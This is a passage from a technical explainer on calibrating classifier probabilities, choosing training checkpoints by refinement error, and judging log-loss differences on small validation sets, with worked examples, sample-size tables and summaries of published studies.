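On the tabular data, structured matrix scaling ranked significantly better than every other method, while temperature scaling was not statistically distinguishable from no correction. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling achieved most of the improvement for the deep networks. Structured matrix scaling lowered their log loss by only a further 0.006 to 0.027, but lowered LeNet-5's by a further 0.139.

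Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments in *CalArena*, a larger benchmark that supports these results. They ranked the methods by how much they improved the Brier score. They argue for judging corrections by a proper score, since a correction can reduce calibration error while discarding useful information. On problems with more than two classes, structured matrix scaling came first on average, and matrix scaling without penalties barely improved on temperature scaling. In the multi-class vision experiments, uncorrected models won fewer than 20% of their comparisons with corrected ones. But on one set of older two-class tabular models, no method consistently beat leaving the model uncorrected.

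Temperature scaling remains the sensible default for comparing neural networks. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only correction of the form Wz + b that never changes a model's top class, so the accuracy figures stay valid. Structured matrix scaling is worth using when the released system will include it and there are enough labelled examples to fit it, but developers then need to remeasure accuracy. They should also choose the method before seeing the test scores, because trying several and keeping the most favourable one is another way of fitting the test set.

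## Choosing when to stop training

Developers train a neural network in epochs, each of which is one pass through the training data. After each epoch they can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the network's weights. They usually keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation log loss, and many also end the run once that loss has gone a set number of epochs without improving. Both practices are called early stopping.

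Stopping when validation log loss rises protects against overfitting, where a network keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. But the loss can also rise because the network is becoming overconfident, even as it gets better at telling the classes apart. Temperature scaling would fix the overconfidence, so this rule can discard a checkpoint that would have been the best after scaling.

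### Why log loss can rise while error falls

A network that already fits its training examples can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident, which increases the log loss from its mistakes on validation cases. If it is still getting better at telling the classes apart, its validation error can fall while its validation log loss rises.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet with stochastic depth on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, by a factor of ten, and both test error and log loss immediately dropped. Log loss then rose for the rest of the run, while test error fell from 29% to 27%.

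*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) reports a similar run and also gives the overall size (norm) of the network's weights. As the norm grew from 13.6 to 27.5, validation log loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

A rising log loss can also mean that the network really is getting worse. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied a two-class linear model with noisy labels and at least as many parameters as training examples. If training never stops, the weights grow without limit and the log loss on new data goes to infinity. The error rate also rose in their simulation. With an ideal stopping point, log loss approaches its lowest possible value as the training set grows. That stopping point depends on the true parameters, which are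 unknown in practice, and the theorem doesn't show how to find it without them.

### Two errors with different minima

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues split the validation log loss into calibration error, which the best remapping of the predicted probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. In a typical deep learning run, calibration error starts to grow as the network becomes overconfident, while refinement error is still falling. The validation loss is therefore lowest at an epoch between the one that minimizes calibration error and the one that minimizes refinement error.

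Suppose a three-class network always gives its top class the same probability and splits the rest evenly between the other two, and that when it is wrong, each of those two is the correct class equally often.

| | Epoch 10 | Epoch 30 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Probability of the top class | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.031 | 0.185 |
| Refinement error | 0.819 | 0.679 | 0.596 |
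| Log loss | 0.819 | 0.710 | 0.781 |

The usual rule selects epoch 30, and temperature scaling lowers its log loss to 0.679. Epoch 100 has a higher raw log loss, but scaling with a temperature of about 1.9 lowers it to 0.596, 12% below the scaled loss at epoch 30.

### The refine-then-calibrate procedure

Berta and colleagues propose choosing the epoch by refinement error alone and dealing with calibration afterwards. For neural networks, they estimate refinement error by the log loss after temperature scaling:

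1. After each epoch, run the network on the validation set and fit a temperature to its logits.
2. Record the validation log loss at that temperature.
3. At the end of the run, keep the checkpoint with the lowest recorded loss.
4. Calibrate that checkpoint, for example with the temperature already fitted to it.

The procedure fits each temperature and scores it on the same validation cases. This could favour checkpoints that suit those cases, but a five-fold cross-validated version worked no better on large tabular datasets, perhaps because the fit has only one parameter. The fit fails if a network classifies every validation case correctly, so the researchers mix a little of the uniform forecast into the scaled one, with a weight of 1/(n + 1) for n validation cases. The lowest recorded loss is still the best of many, so the final score should come from a test set.

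If users will see the raw probabilities, developers should still choose by raw log loss, which in the example means epoch 30.

### Results on images

Berta and colleagues trained two image networks, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Each run lasted 300 epochs, with 10% of the training data held back for validation. They compared four ways of choosing the epoch and applied temperature scaling to every chosen checkpoint, including those chosen by the usual rule. The table shows the average test log loss for each method.

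| | Chosen by log loss | Chosen by Brier score | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by log loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.014 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
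| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

The evidence is clearest on CIFAR-100, where the new rule lowered log loss by about 3% for both networks and its 95% confidence intervals don't overlap with those of the usual rule. On CIFAR-10 the reductions were 4% and 2%, but the intervals overlap. On SVHN the reductions were 1% or less.

The improvement on CIFAR-100 did not come from higher accuracy, since the ResNet-18 was 73.2% accurate under the usual rule and 73.0% under the new one. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%, but using accuracy or the Brier score to choose when to stop also gave 95.1%.

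The size of the benefit also depends on how the network is trained. Berta and colleagues observed that the learning-rate schedule and the strength of regularisation affected how calibration error changed during a run. For the paper's opening graph, which shows the two minima far apart, the researchers trained without weight decay to make the effect more visible.

### Results on tabular data

The same paper tested three models on 196 tabular datasets with between 1,000 and 100,000 rows: XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, a simple neural network, and a stronger recent neural network called RealMLP. For XGBoost, choosing the epoch means choosing how many trees to keep. The researchers split each dataset at random five times into 64% training, 16% validation and 20% test data. They tried 30 random settings per split and used the same criterion to choose both the settings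 and the epoch.

On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 rows, using scaled loss to choose when to stop training usually gave a lower test log loss than using raw loss. The largest increases in test loss were much smaller than the largest decreases. The paper plots the differences for each dataset but doesn't tabulate them. Using scaled loss also tended to improve accuracy, sometimes even compared with using accuracy to choose when to stop.

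The results were too noisy to show a clear advantage on datasets with fewer than about 10,000 rows (1,600 validation cases), which make up two thirds of the total. They were also less clear on easy datasets, where losses are close to zero and a tiny difference can be a large percentage. Berta and colleagues warn that the scaled loss can be more prone to overfitting when the validation set is small, and suggest using cross-validation, ensembling or a regularised correction in that case.

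### Stopping on accuracy or the Brier score

Overconfidence doesn't affect validation accuracy, but accuracy captures only part of refinement error. On the larger tabular datasets, using accuracy to choose when to stop training often gave a poor log loss, even after temperature scaling.

Choosing checkpoints by accuracy also makes temperature scaling more important. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) compared several classification methods using checkpoints chosen by validation log loss and then by validation accuracy. The conclusions about accuracy stayed the same, but calibration was more sensitive to the selection rule, because the accuracy rule selected checkpoints with more extreme probabilities.

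The Brier score is less sensitive than log loss to sharp changes in calibration error, so Berta and colleagues suggest it for developers who don't want to fit a temperature after every epoch. In the image experiments, it came within 0.001 of the scaled loss on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but on CIFAR-100 it was about 0.03 worse and no better than raw log loss. On the larger tabular datasets, it did about as well as raw log loss. With default settings on those datasets, the best epoch by raw log loss came earliest on average, the best by Brier score came later, and the best by accuracy came late.

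### Confidence as length, skill as direction

Berta and colleagues also analyse a simple model in which they can calculate both errors. There are two equally common classes, whose inputs follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ and with means μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weight vector w gives the first class a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-w^\top x})$. The true probabilities have the same form, with weights $w^* = 2\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Two quantities then determine the classifier's log loss:

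$$\text{confidence} = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}, \qquad \text{skill} = \frac{w^\top \Sigma w^*}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}$$

Doubling w doubles the confidence but leaves the skill unchanged, because skill depends only on the direction of w. Refinement error and the error rate depend only on skill, and both fall as skill rises. Calibration error is zero when confidence equals skill. For example, a classifier with a skill of 2 is wrong 15.9% of the time. If its confidence is 4, its logits are twice as large as they should be, and dividing them by a temperature of 2 removes all the calibration error.

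Training does not ensure that confidence and skill match. To show this, the researchers analyse logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, varying the penalty's strength instead of the length of training. In an example with half as many features as training cases and a lowest possible error rate of 10%, choosing the penalty by refinement error and then calibrating lowers the log loss by 2%. In other settings the reduction reaches 25%.

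Whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first depends on the data. When most features are about equally informative, calibration error usually reaches its minimum first as the penalty weakens, which matches what the researchers saw in image networks. When only a few features are informative, refinement error tends to reach its minimum first, so the refinement rule stops training earlier than the usual rule.

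Weakening a penalty only roughly matches the effect of training for longer. For a broad class of problems that includes logistic regression, Wu and colleagues proved that the weight vector reached by training and the matching one reached with a penalty can differ in length by a factor of between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by up to 45 degrees.

### When averaging changes the best epoch

The best epoch can also change when developers average several models. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) studied temperature scaling, ensembling and stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from different epochs of one run. It found that a model that performs worse than another before these steps can perform better after them. On a version of CIFAR-10 with about 40% wrong labels, single networks had their lowest test error at around epoch 5, while an ensemble of weight-averaged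 networks had its lowest at around epoch 60.

The table compares the test log loss from choosing the epoch before or after applying these steps. FMoW is a set of satellite images in 62 land-use classes.

| | Averaged weights, chosen before | Averaged weights, chosen after | Ensemble, chosen before | Ensemble, chosen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 0.269 | 0.270 | 0.234 | 0.233 |
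| CIFAR-10, about 40% wrong labels | 1.483 | 1.443 | 1.437 | 1.399 |
| FMoW | 1.627 | 1.554 | 1.494 | 1.305 |

There was almost no gain on the original labels. Ranjan and colleagues attribute the difference to mislabelled examples, which a network memorises late in training while still learning useful patterns from correct ones. Its predictions for mislabelled training examples changed between epochs about twice as often as for the rest, so averaging cancels much of what it memorised.

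These results only partly support the refine-then-calibrate rule, because every comparison in the table combines temperature scaling with some form of averaging. On FMoW, choosing the ensemble's epoch afterwards also cut its test error from 37.95% to 34.93%. Temperature scaling the finished ensemble can't change its top class, so it can't explain that drop.

The researchers found a similar effect when they fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on chat data. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, improved more than 1.5 times as much when they chose the epoch by the results after all three steps as when they chose it before applying them.

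In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, using the ensemble's joint loss to decide when to stop led to longer training, which could make individual networks worse while the ensemble improved.

### Picking a checkpoint and ending a run

Berta and colleagues always trained for the full number of epochs and chose a checkpoint afterwards. Their experiments therefore don't show how well the scaled loss works for deciding when to stop training.

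Which validation criterion works better can depend on whether you choose a checkpoint from a finished run or stop training early. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared criteria on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, and found that none was best everywhere. One of their targets was macro-F1, a measure of classification quality that weights all classes equally. For tabular networks trained with log loss, they measured how far the chosen checkpoint's test macro-F1 fell below the best in the full run. In the worst 5% of cases, the shortfall was at least 17.1% when they chose from a finished run by validation macro-F1, and at least 31.2% when they chose by validation log loss. When they instead stopped training after 20 epochs without improvement, the shortfall was at least 43.4% for macro-F1 and at least 33.5% for log loss.

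The study did not test log loss after temperature scaling, and it evaluated models by their classifications instead of their probabilities. It therefore neither confirms nor refutes the refine-then-calibrate results, which nobody seems to have directly replicated.

*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) builds the same separation into training. Its method first trains the main body of the network to distinguish the classes, then freezes that part and trains only the final layer, using losses that include calibration.

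Stopping a run based on raw log loss is risky for developers who plan to use temperature scaling, because training may end before it reaches the best checkpoint. Ranjan and colleagues recommend monitoring the loss after applying the planned corrections instead. They also found that weight averaging made the loss curve much smoother, so a chance rise was less likely to end the run. Developers can avoid the problem by training for the full planned length and choosing a checkpoint afterwards, if the compute budget allows.

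## Judging log loss on a small validation set

Developers choose checkpoints and compare networks using log losses measured on a limited number of cases. Another validation set from the same source would give somewhat different losses, and a different checkpoint or network might score best. With a few hundred cases, chance alone can produce differences in loss as large as most of those in the tables above.

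### The standard error

Log loss is an average, so the usual formula for the uncertainty of an average applies. If the losses on n independent cases are $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ and their mean is L, then

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i - L)^2}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error is roughly how far the measured log loss L tends to be from the value the same network would get on unlimited similar cases. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of L.

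A calibrated model that always forecasts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with the top class first, has a loss of 0.223 in 80% of cases and 2.303 in the other 20%. Its average log loss is therefore 0.639, and the standard deviation of its losses is (2.303 − 0.223) × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.83.

| Cases | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.083 | 0.48 to 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.59 to 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.62 to 0.66 |

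The interval for 100 cases is wide enough to include the true log losses of Models 1, 2 and 3 from the earlier examples, which range from 0.568 to 0.779.

Overconfidence makes log loss noisier as well as higher. Model 1, which forecast (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) and was right 80% of the time, has a per-case log loss with a standard deviation of 1.46. Dividing its logits by 1.75 reduces this to 0.83, so estimating the uncorrected model's mean loss with the same standard error takes about three times as many cases.

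The formula describes one trained network. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (Gressmann, Király and colleagues, 2019) shows that the average loss on independent test cases is a good estimate for a particular trained network, but usually not for the method that produced it. Training again from different random starting weights would give a different network with a different log loss. A claim that one training method beats another therefore needs several training runs of each, however large the validation set is.

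### Rare large losses

The standard error can be badly wrong when a few rare cases account for much of the loss, because a small validation set will often contain none of them. Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 0.000001 in one case out of 1,000. Each such case has a loss of 13.8, and together they add 0.014 to the true log loss. A validation set of 500 contains none of them 61% of the time ($0.999^{500}$). If it contains one, that case adds 0.028 to the measured log loss, twice what these cases add to the true log loss.

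The estimated standard error is too small in exactly the sets where the measured log loss is too low. As an extreme example, suppose the same network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 in every case except the rare ones, so its true log loss is 0.024. In the 61% of 500-case sets that contain no rare case, every loss is 0.010 and the estimated standard error is zero. With one rare case in the set, the measured log loss is 0.038 and the estimated standard error is 0.028. The nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 39% of the time. A real network's losses vary more than this, so the estimated standard error would not be zero, but it would still not account for rare cases missing from the set.

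No formula can recover the size of losses that aren't in the validation set. When a model gives the correct class a probability of one in a million, the loss for that case is 13.8 nats. If such cases occur once in 1,000, a validation set needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A set of 500 that contains none is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 0.6%, which would add about 0.08 nats to the true mean log loss.

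Developers can limit how much a single case affects the average by mixing a uniform forecast into every prediction. For a three-class network, giving the uniform forecast 1% of the weight caps the loss on any case at 5.7 and never raises it by more than 0.01. The log loss then measures the modified network, so the released system has to include the mixing too.

### Comparing two models

Two networks scored on the same cases usually find the same ones hard. A blurred photograph tends to raise both losses. Subtracting one loss from the other, case by case, removes much of this shared variation. If the standard deviations of the two networks' losses are $s_A$ and $s_B$, and the correlation between the losses is r, then the standard deviation of the differences is

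$$s_d = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2 r s_A s_B}$$

If two networks' losses each have a standard deviation of 0.83 and their correlation is 0.935, the paired difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.30. Scoring the networks on separate sets of cases would reduce the correlation to zero and raise this figure to 1.18.

A comparison can then go as follows:

1. On every case, subtract model B's loss from model A's.
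2. Average the differences, and divide their standard deviation by √n to get the standard error.
3. Bootstrap the average. Draw n cases at random from the validation set, allowing repeats and keeping each case's two losses together, and average the differences. Do this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is an interval for the true difference.
4. If some cases are related, such as several scans of one patient, draw whole patients in step 3 instead of single scans.
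5. Look at the cases with the largest differences, and check how much the average depends on them.

The bootstrap allows for a lopsided distribution of differences, which is common with log loss, whereas the interval from step 2 is always symmetric. But the bootstrap can only redraw cases that are already in the set. In the example above, 61% of sets contain no rare large loss, and every bootstrap sample from one of those sets would also have a log loss of 0.010.

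Step 4 can matter more than the choice between the two intervals. If the cases come in groups of m related cases, and the differences within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average difference is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the value from the simple formula. For example, with 1,000 scans from 100 patients, ten each, and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large, so the average is about as precise as one from 270 independent scans.

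In step 5, a difference of 13.8 on one case in a set of 500 moves the average by 0.028. If leaving out one or two cases reverses the ranking, the set is too small to show which model is better. Those cases should still count in the reported score unless their labels are wrong, because log loss is meant to penalise confident mistakes. Anyone who corrects labels should check the worst cases of both models, since checking only the new model's would favour it.

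### Two ways to get the comparison wrong

Many people compare two models by checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) conclude that one model is better only if its log-likelihood minus two standard errors is above the other's log-likelihood plus two standard errors. This rule rarely declares a false winner, but it ignores the pairing. For the two networks above, whose log losses differ by 0.02, it would need about 27,700 cases, while the paired interval would exclude zero with fewer than 900. The rule did little harm in their experiments, which used test sets of 10,000 simulated cases, but on a small validation set it would miss most real differences.

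The other mistake is to use a test that ignores how large the differences are. Gressmann and colleagues recommend paired tests, and suggest that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test may be preferable to a t-test when the differences are far from normal. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, then compares the total ranks of the differences favoring each model. This limits the influence of extreme values, but those values often determine which model has the lower log loss.

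Models A and B from the five-case example illustrate the problem. Suppose they are tested on 100 cases and both are right on the same 80. A's loss is lower than B's by 0.213 on each of those 80 cases and higher by 5.01 on each of the other 20. A's log loss is therefore 0.83 higher, and B is significantly better by a paired t-test (t = 4.0). But A is significantly better by the Wilcoxon test (p = 0.01), because A has the lower loss on 80 cases and the test uses only the ranks of the differences, not their sizes. Comparing the models on log loss requires a test of the average difference.

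### How many cases a comparison needs

If the observed gap is Δ, the 95% interval excludes zero when

$$n > \left(\frac{1.96\, s_d}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

A gap of 0.02 with a paired deviation of 0.3 therefore needs 865 cases. That is too few for planning a study, because if the true gap is 0.02, the observed gap will be smaller half the time, so 865 cases give only about a 50% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance, called the "power", to 80% means replacing the 1.96 in the formula with 1.96 + 0.84, which gives 1,766 cases. The table uses the same paired deviation.

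| Gap in log loss | Cases for the interval to exclude zero at that observed gap | Cases for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 139 | 283 |
| 0.02 | 865 | 1,766 |
| 0.01 | 3,458 | 7,064 |
| 0.005 | 13,830 | 28,256 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of cases needed. The paired deviation matters just as much, and developers can estimate it from any two earlier models of the same kind. The first row is the least reliable, because the normal approximation behind the formula may not hold with only a hundred or so cases.

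The formula is also useful for checking published comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet with stochastic depth had a log loss of 0.1718 after temperature scaling, compared with 0.1750 for DenseNet-40. With 10,000 test images, the interval for this gap excludes zero only if the paired deviation is below 0.16. If the two networks' losses differed by 1.5 on just 4% of the images, with each network having the lower loss on half of them, the deviation would already be 0.3.

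The number of cases can be misleading when the outcome of interest is rare. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) studied forecasts that divide a region into cells and give each cell a probability of an earthquake. One calculation used 10,000 cells, each with a true probability of 0.001. They compared a correct forecast with one that gave a third of that probability, and declared a winner only if the 95% interval for the difference in score excluded zero. With log loss, the correct forecast won 30% of the time, the wrong one won 0.05% of the time, and neither won 70% of the time.

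Ten thousand cases give so little information here because only about ten of them contain an earthquake. Similarly, the information in a validation set for a rare disease depends on how many patients have the disease, and a hundred thousand healthy patients add little. Serafini and colleagues point out that developers can do this calculation before seeing any outcomes, to check whether the planned data could distinguish the forecasts.

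### When normal-theory intervals fail

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. The number of values needed depends on how they are distributed. Most of the recent evidence on this comes from language model benchmarks, where each question is usually scored as right or wrong, or with a number between fixed limits.

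*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% normal-theory intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. When a model answers every question correctly, its scores don't vary, so the normal-theory interval shrinks to a single point, just as the standard error was zero in the example of rare large losses.

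When several questions concerned the same passage of text, even standard errors adjusted for the grouping gave poor intervals on small benchmarks. In paired comparisons of two models, only Bayesian methods gave intervals with close to the right coverage. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation works well for thousands of independent questions.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the bootstrap from simulations with fewer than 100 cases, and warns against using it at that size. It recommends paired comparisons, and the accompanying software does not report statistics on fewer than 15 cases. The software accepts scores without an upper limit, but the study did not focus on them.

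These findings are a warning for log loss, but the better intervals in Bowyer and colleagues' study for a single model's accuracy don't transfer to it. Those intervals work because a right-or-wrong score has only one unknown, the true accuracy, which also determines how much the score varies. Log loss has no upper limit, and its variation depends on losses that a small set may not contain. Normal-theory intervals will therefore probably do worse on log loss than on accuracy when a network makes rare, confident mistakes. The bootstrap in step 3 is useful for a few hundred cases or more, mainly to reveal skewness. With fewer than about a hundred cases, neither the normal-theory interval nor the bootstrap interval is very reliable.

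Serafini and colleagues tested log scores directly in a more realistic simulation. They took a published earthquake forecast for 8,993 cells in Italy as the truth and compared it with versions in which every probability was too high or too low by the same factor. Nominal 95% intervals for the difference in log score contained the true difference 88% to 96% of the time, usually less than 95%. Coverage was closest to 95% when the altered probabilities were more than six times too high. A shortfall of a few percentage points is tolerable, but it took nearly 9,000 cells to get that close.

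*Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) examined the reliability of the paired standard error. The study compared Bayesian regression models by log score, predicting each observation with a model fitted to all the others. The standard error was often too small, and it was least reliable when the two models made similar predictions, when the data contained outliers that neither model could explain, and when there were few observations. When the models made similar predictions, the errors could stay skewed no matter how much data there was.

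These results apply only partly to a neural network with a separate validation set, because much of the difficulty comes from using each observation for both fitting and scoring. But outliers and small samples cause problems with a separate set too. The result on similar models is a smaller concern, because choosing the worse of two models does little harm when their predictions are nearly the same.

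### The best of twenty models

The calculations so far assume that someone picked the two models before seeing their scores. Developers usually train many versions and report the one with the lowest validation log loss. That version is likely to be good, but its log loss is also likely to be low partly by chance.

Suppose 20 models are equally good and their measured log losses have independent, normally distributed errors. The lowest of the 20 measured losses is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true value. The figure is 1.16 for five models, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, so each added model increases the bias by less. With 1,000 validation cases and a standard deviation of 0.83 per case, 1.87 standard errors is 0.049.

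Models scored on the same validation set have correlated errors, which makes the bias smaller. A set that happens to contain easy cases lowers all 20 scores together, and this shared shift doesn't affect which model is chosen. If every pair of models has correlation r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r). With the correlation of 0.935 used above, it falls from 0.049 to 0.013, which is still more than half of the 0.02 gap in the sample-size example.

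Choosing a checkpoint is the same kind of selection. A run of 300 epochs gives 300 candidates, although neighbouring checkpoints are so similar that they count as far fewer. Choosing a temperature, random seed or set of training images by validation loss adds to the bias.

Selection bias harms the reported log loss more than the choice of model. If all 20 models are equally good, it makes no difference which one the developers pick, but the winner's validation log loss is still too low. The bias also distorts comparisons with a baseline. A new method with 20 tuned versions tends to beat a single untuned version of an old method, even if the methods are equally good.

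Comparing every pair of models can produce many false positives. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, nine or ten of the 95% intervals would exclude zero on average. Arawjo recommends widening the intervals to account for the number of comparisons, and notes that the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by that number, is too strict when the comparisons share the same cases. A simpler solution is to choose one baseline and one challenger in advance.

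### Corrections that overfit

Fitting a calibration method also selects a model, but from a continuous range of candidates instead of a list of 20. A method with more parameters can more easily fit the noise in a small validation set. The table compares test log loss after temperature scaling and after matrix scaling for three networks that Guo and colleagues tested. "Birds" is a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

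| Network and dataset | Validation images | Parameters in matrix scaling | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 110 | 0.329 | 0.210 | 0.205 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 10,100 | 1.498 | 1.044 | 2.564 |
| ResNet-50, Birds | 2,897 | 40,200 | 0.979 | 0.879 | 2.334 |

On CIFAR-10, 5,000 images were plenty to fit matrix scaling's 110 parameters, and it did slightly better than temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling had 10,100 parameters to fit with the same number of images, and it raised the log loss by more than 1 and the test error from 27.8% to 38.8%.

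If a correction with p parameters has roughly the right form, a standard large-sample approximation is that fitting it on n cases raises its expected log loss on new cases by about p/(2n) above the lowest it could achieve. Its log loss on the fitting cases is too low by about the same amount. For one temperature and 5,000 images, p/(2n) is 0.0001, which is negligible. For matrix scaling on CIFAR-100, it is about 1.0. The approximation isn't accurate when there are more parameters than cases, as there are here, but the actual increase over temperature scaling was of the same order, at 1.52.

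Methods that sort predictions into bins can overfit too. For each class, histogram binning replaces all the probabilities in a bin with the frequency of that class observed in the bin. Guo and colleagues had 25,000 ImageNet validation images for 1,000 classes, about 25 per class. Histogram binning raised DenseNet-161's log loss from 0.934 to 1.472 and its error rate from 22.6% to 48.3%.

Guo and colleagues predicted that any correction with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small validation set, even with regularisation. Structured matrix scaling later succeeded, which suggests that their prediction was too pessimistic, at least when the penalties keep the correction close to a single temperature on small datasets.

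Even a single fitted temperature drops to zero when the network makes no errors on the validation set, which is quite likely if the set is small. A network that is 99% accurate will classify 100 random cases without error 37% of the time, and 300 cases 5% of the time. If its outputs are then scaled by that temperature, its first mistake will have infinite log loss.

Mattei and Loureiro note that when a network makes no errors on the validation set, the input may fully determine the class, in which case a temperature near zero is correct. More often, they think, the set is too small. The best remedy is to collect more cases, if possible. Otherwise, developers can forbid temperatures below 1 or smooth the fit.

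Berta and colleagues' smoothing mixes a little of the uniform forecast into the network's predictions. With ten classes and 100 validation cases, this caps the loss on any case at 6.9. If the network is 99% accurate on new cases, its expected log loss would be 0.078, even at a temperature of zero. This is almost exactly the loss of a calibrated model that always gives its top class a probability of 0.99. Smoothing therefore gives a sensible overall level of confidence, but at a temperature of zero the network no longer distinguishes easy cases from hard ones.

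### Nested validation and an untouched test set

The simplest way to protect against both selection bias and overfitted corrections is to score an untouched test set once, after every choice is final. That score has no selection bias, however many models the developers tried, though it has its own standard error. If they try something else after seeing the score, the test set becomes another validation set.

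When labels are scarce, setting aside a test set leaves fewer cases for validation and makes the log loss estimate less precise. If 2,000 held-out cases are split evenly between validation and test sets, the standard error of a log loss with a standard deviation of 0.83 across cases rises from 0.019 to 0.026. Cross-validation avoids some of this loss of precision. Developers divide the data into, say, five parts, train five networks that each leave out a different part, and score each network on the part it left out, so every case contributes a held-out loss.

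If they also use these losses to choose between settings, the lowest cross-validated loss has the same selection bias as before. Gressmann and colleagues therefore recommend nested validation for tuning. It works as follows:

1. Set aside one of the five parts.
2. Choose the settings by cross-validation within the other four parts, and fit any temperature there too.
3. Train a network with the chosen settings on those four parts, and score it on the part that was set aside.
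4. Repeat for each of the five parts, and average the losses over all the cases.

Nested cross-validation with 20 settings and five parts at both levels takes 505 training runs, which is practical for small tabular networks but infeasible for large ones. If a large network is already trained, developers can repeatedly split the held-out cases to fit and score a temperature, which takes less computation.

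Cross-validation also measures something slightly different from a test set. Each part may end up with different settings, so the average loss describes the whole procedure of tuning and training, whereas the loss on a test set describes the network that the developers will release. The cross-validated average also has a less reliable standard error. Sivula and colleagues cite a proof that no formula for the variance of a cross-validated score is unbiased in general, because the training sets overlap and the losses are therefore not independent. The ordinary formula can still give a rough estimate, but it shouldn't be used to decide a close comparison.

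### Log loss against accuracy as a low-noise measure

Accuracy measures only whether the top class was correct in each case, which discards information that can make a comparison much easier. It may still look safer than log loss on a small validation set, because it has no rare large losses and there are good methods for computing its confidence intervals.

Models 2 and 3 have the same top class in every case, so their accuracy is the same on any validation set. Their log losses differ by 0.167 because Model 3 separates easy cases from hard ones. The standard deviation of the per-case differences is 0.46, so the formula for 80% power gives 59 cases. That number is too low, because Model 3 makes a confident mistake on one case in 100 and a set of 59 will often contain none. A few hundred cases would be enough to detect the difference reliably.

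The best large-scale evidence comes from language models. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) compares 30 benchmarks by how well they separate good models from bad ones. It defines a benchmark's signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few training checkpoints, with both divided by the average score.

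Replacing accuracy with a score based on the likelihood of the correct answer often raised the signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, which contains short programming tasks. A likelihood score changes a little whenever the model's probabilities change, but accuracy changes only when an answer flips between wrong and right.

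Heineman and colleagues tested whether the ranking of small models predicted the ranking of larger ones with a billion parameters, using models that earlier researchers had trained on 25 different collections of text. The small models' ranking was a better predictor on benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio (a correlation of 0.79).

This is good evidence that likelihood is a steadier guide than accuracy during development, but the study measures how much a score moves between checkpoints on a fixed set of questions, not the sampling error discussed in this section. A score could be steady between checkpoints and still be misleading because the benchmark has too few questions. The two kinds of noise need separate checks, and averaging over several late checkpoints reduces only the noise between checkpoints.

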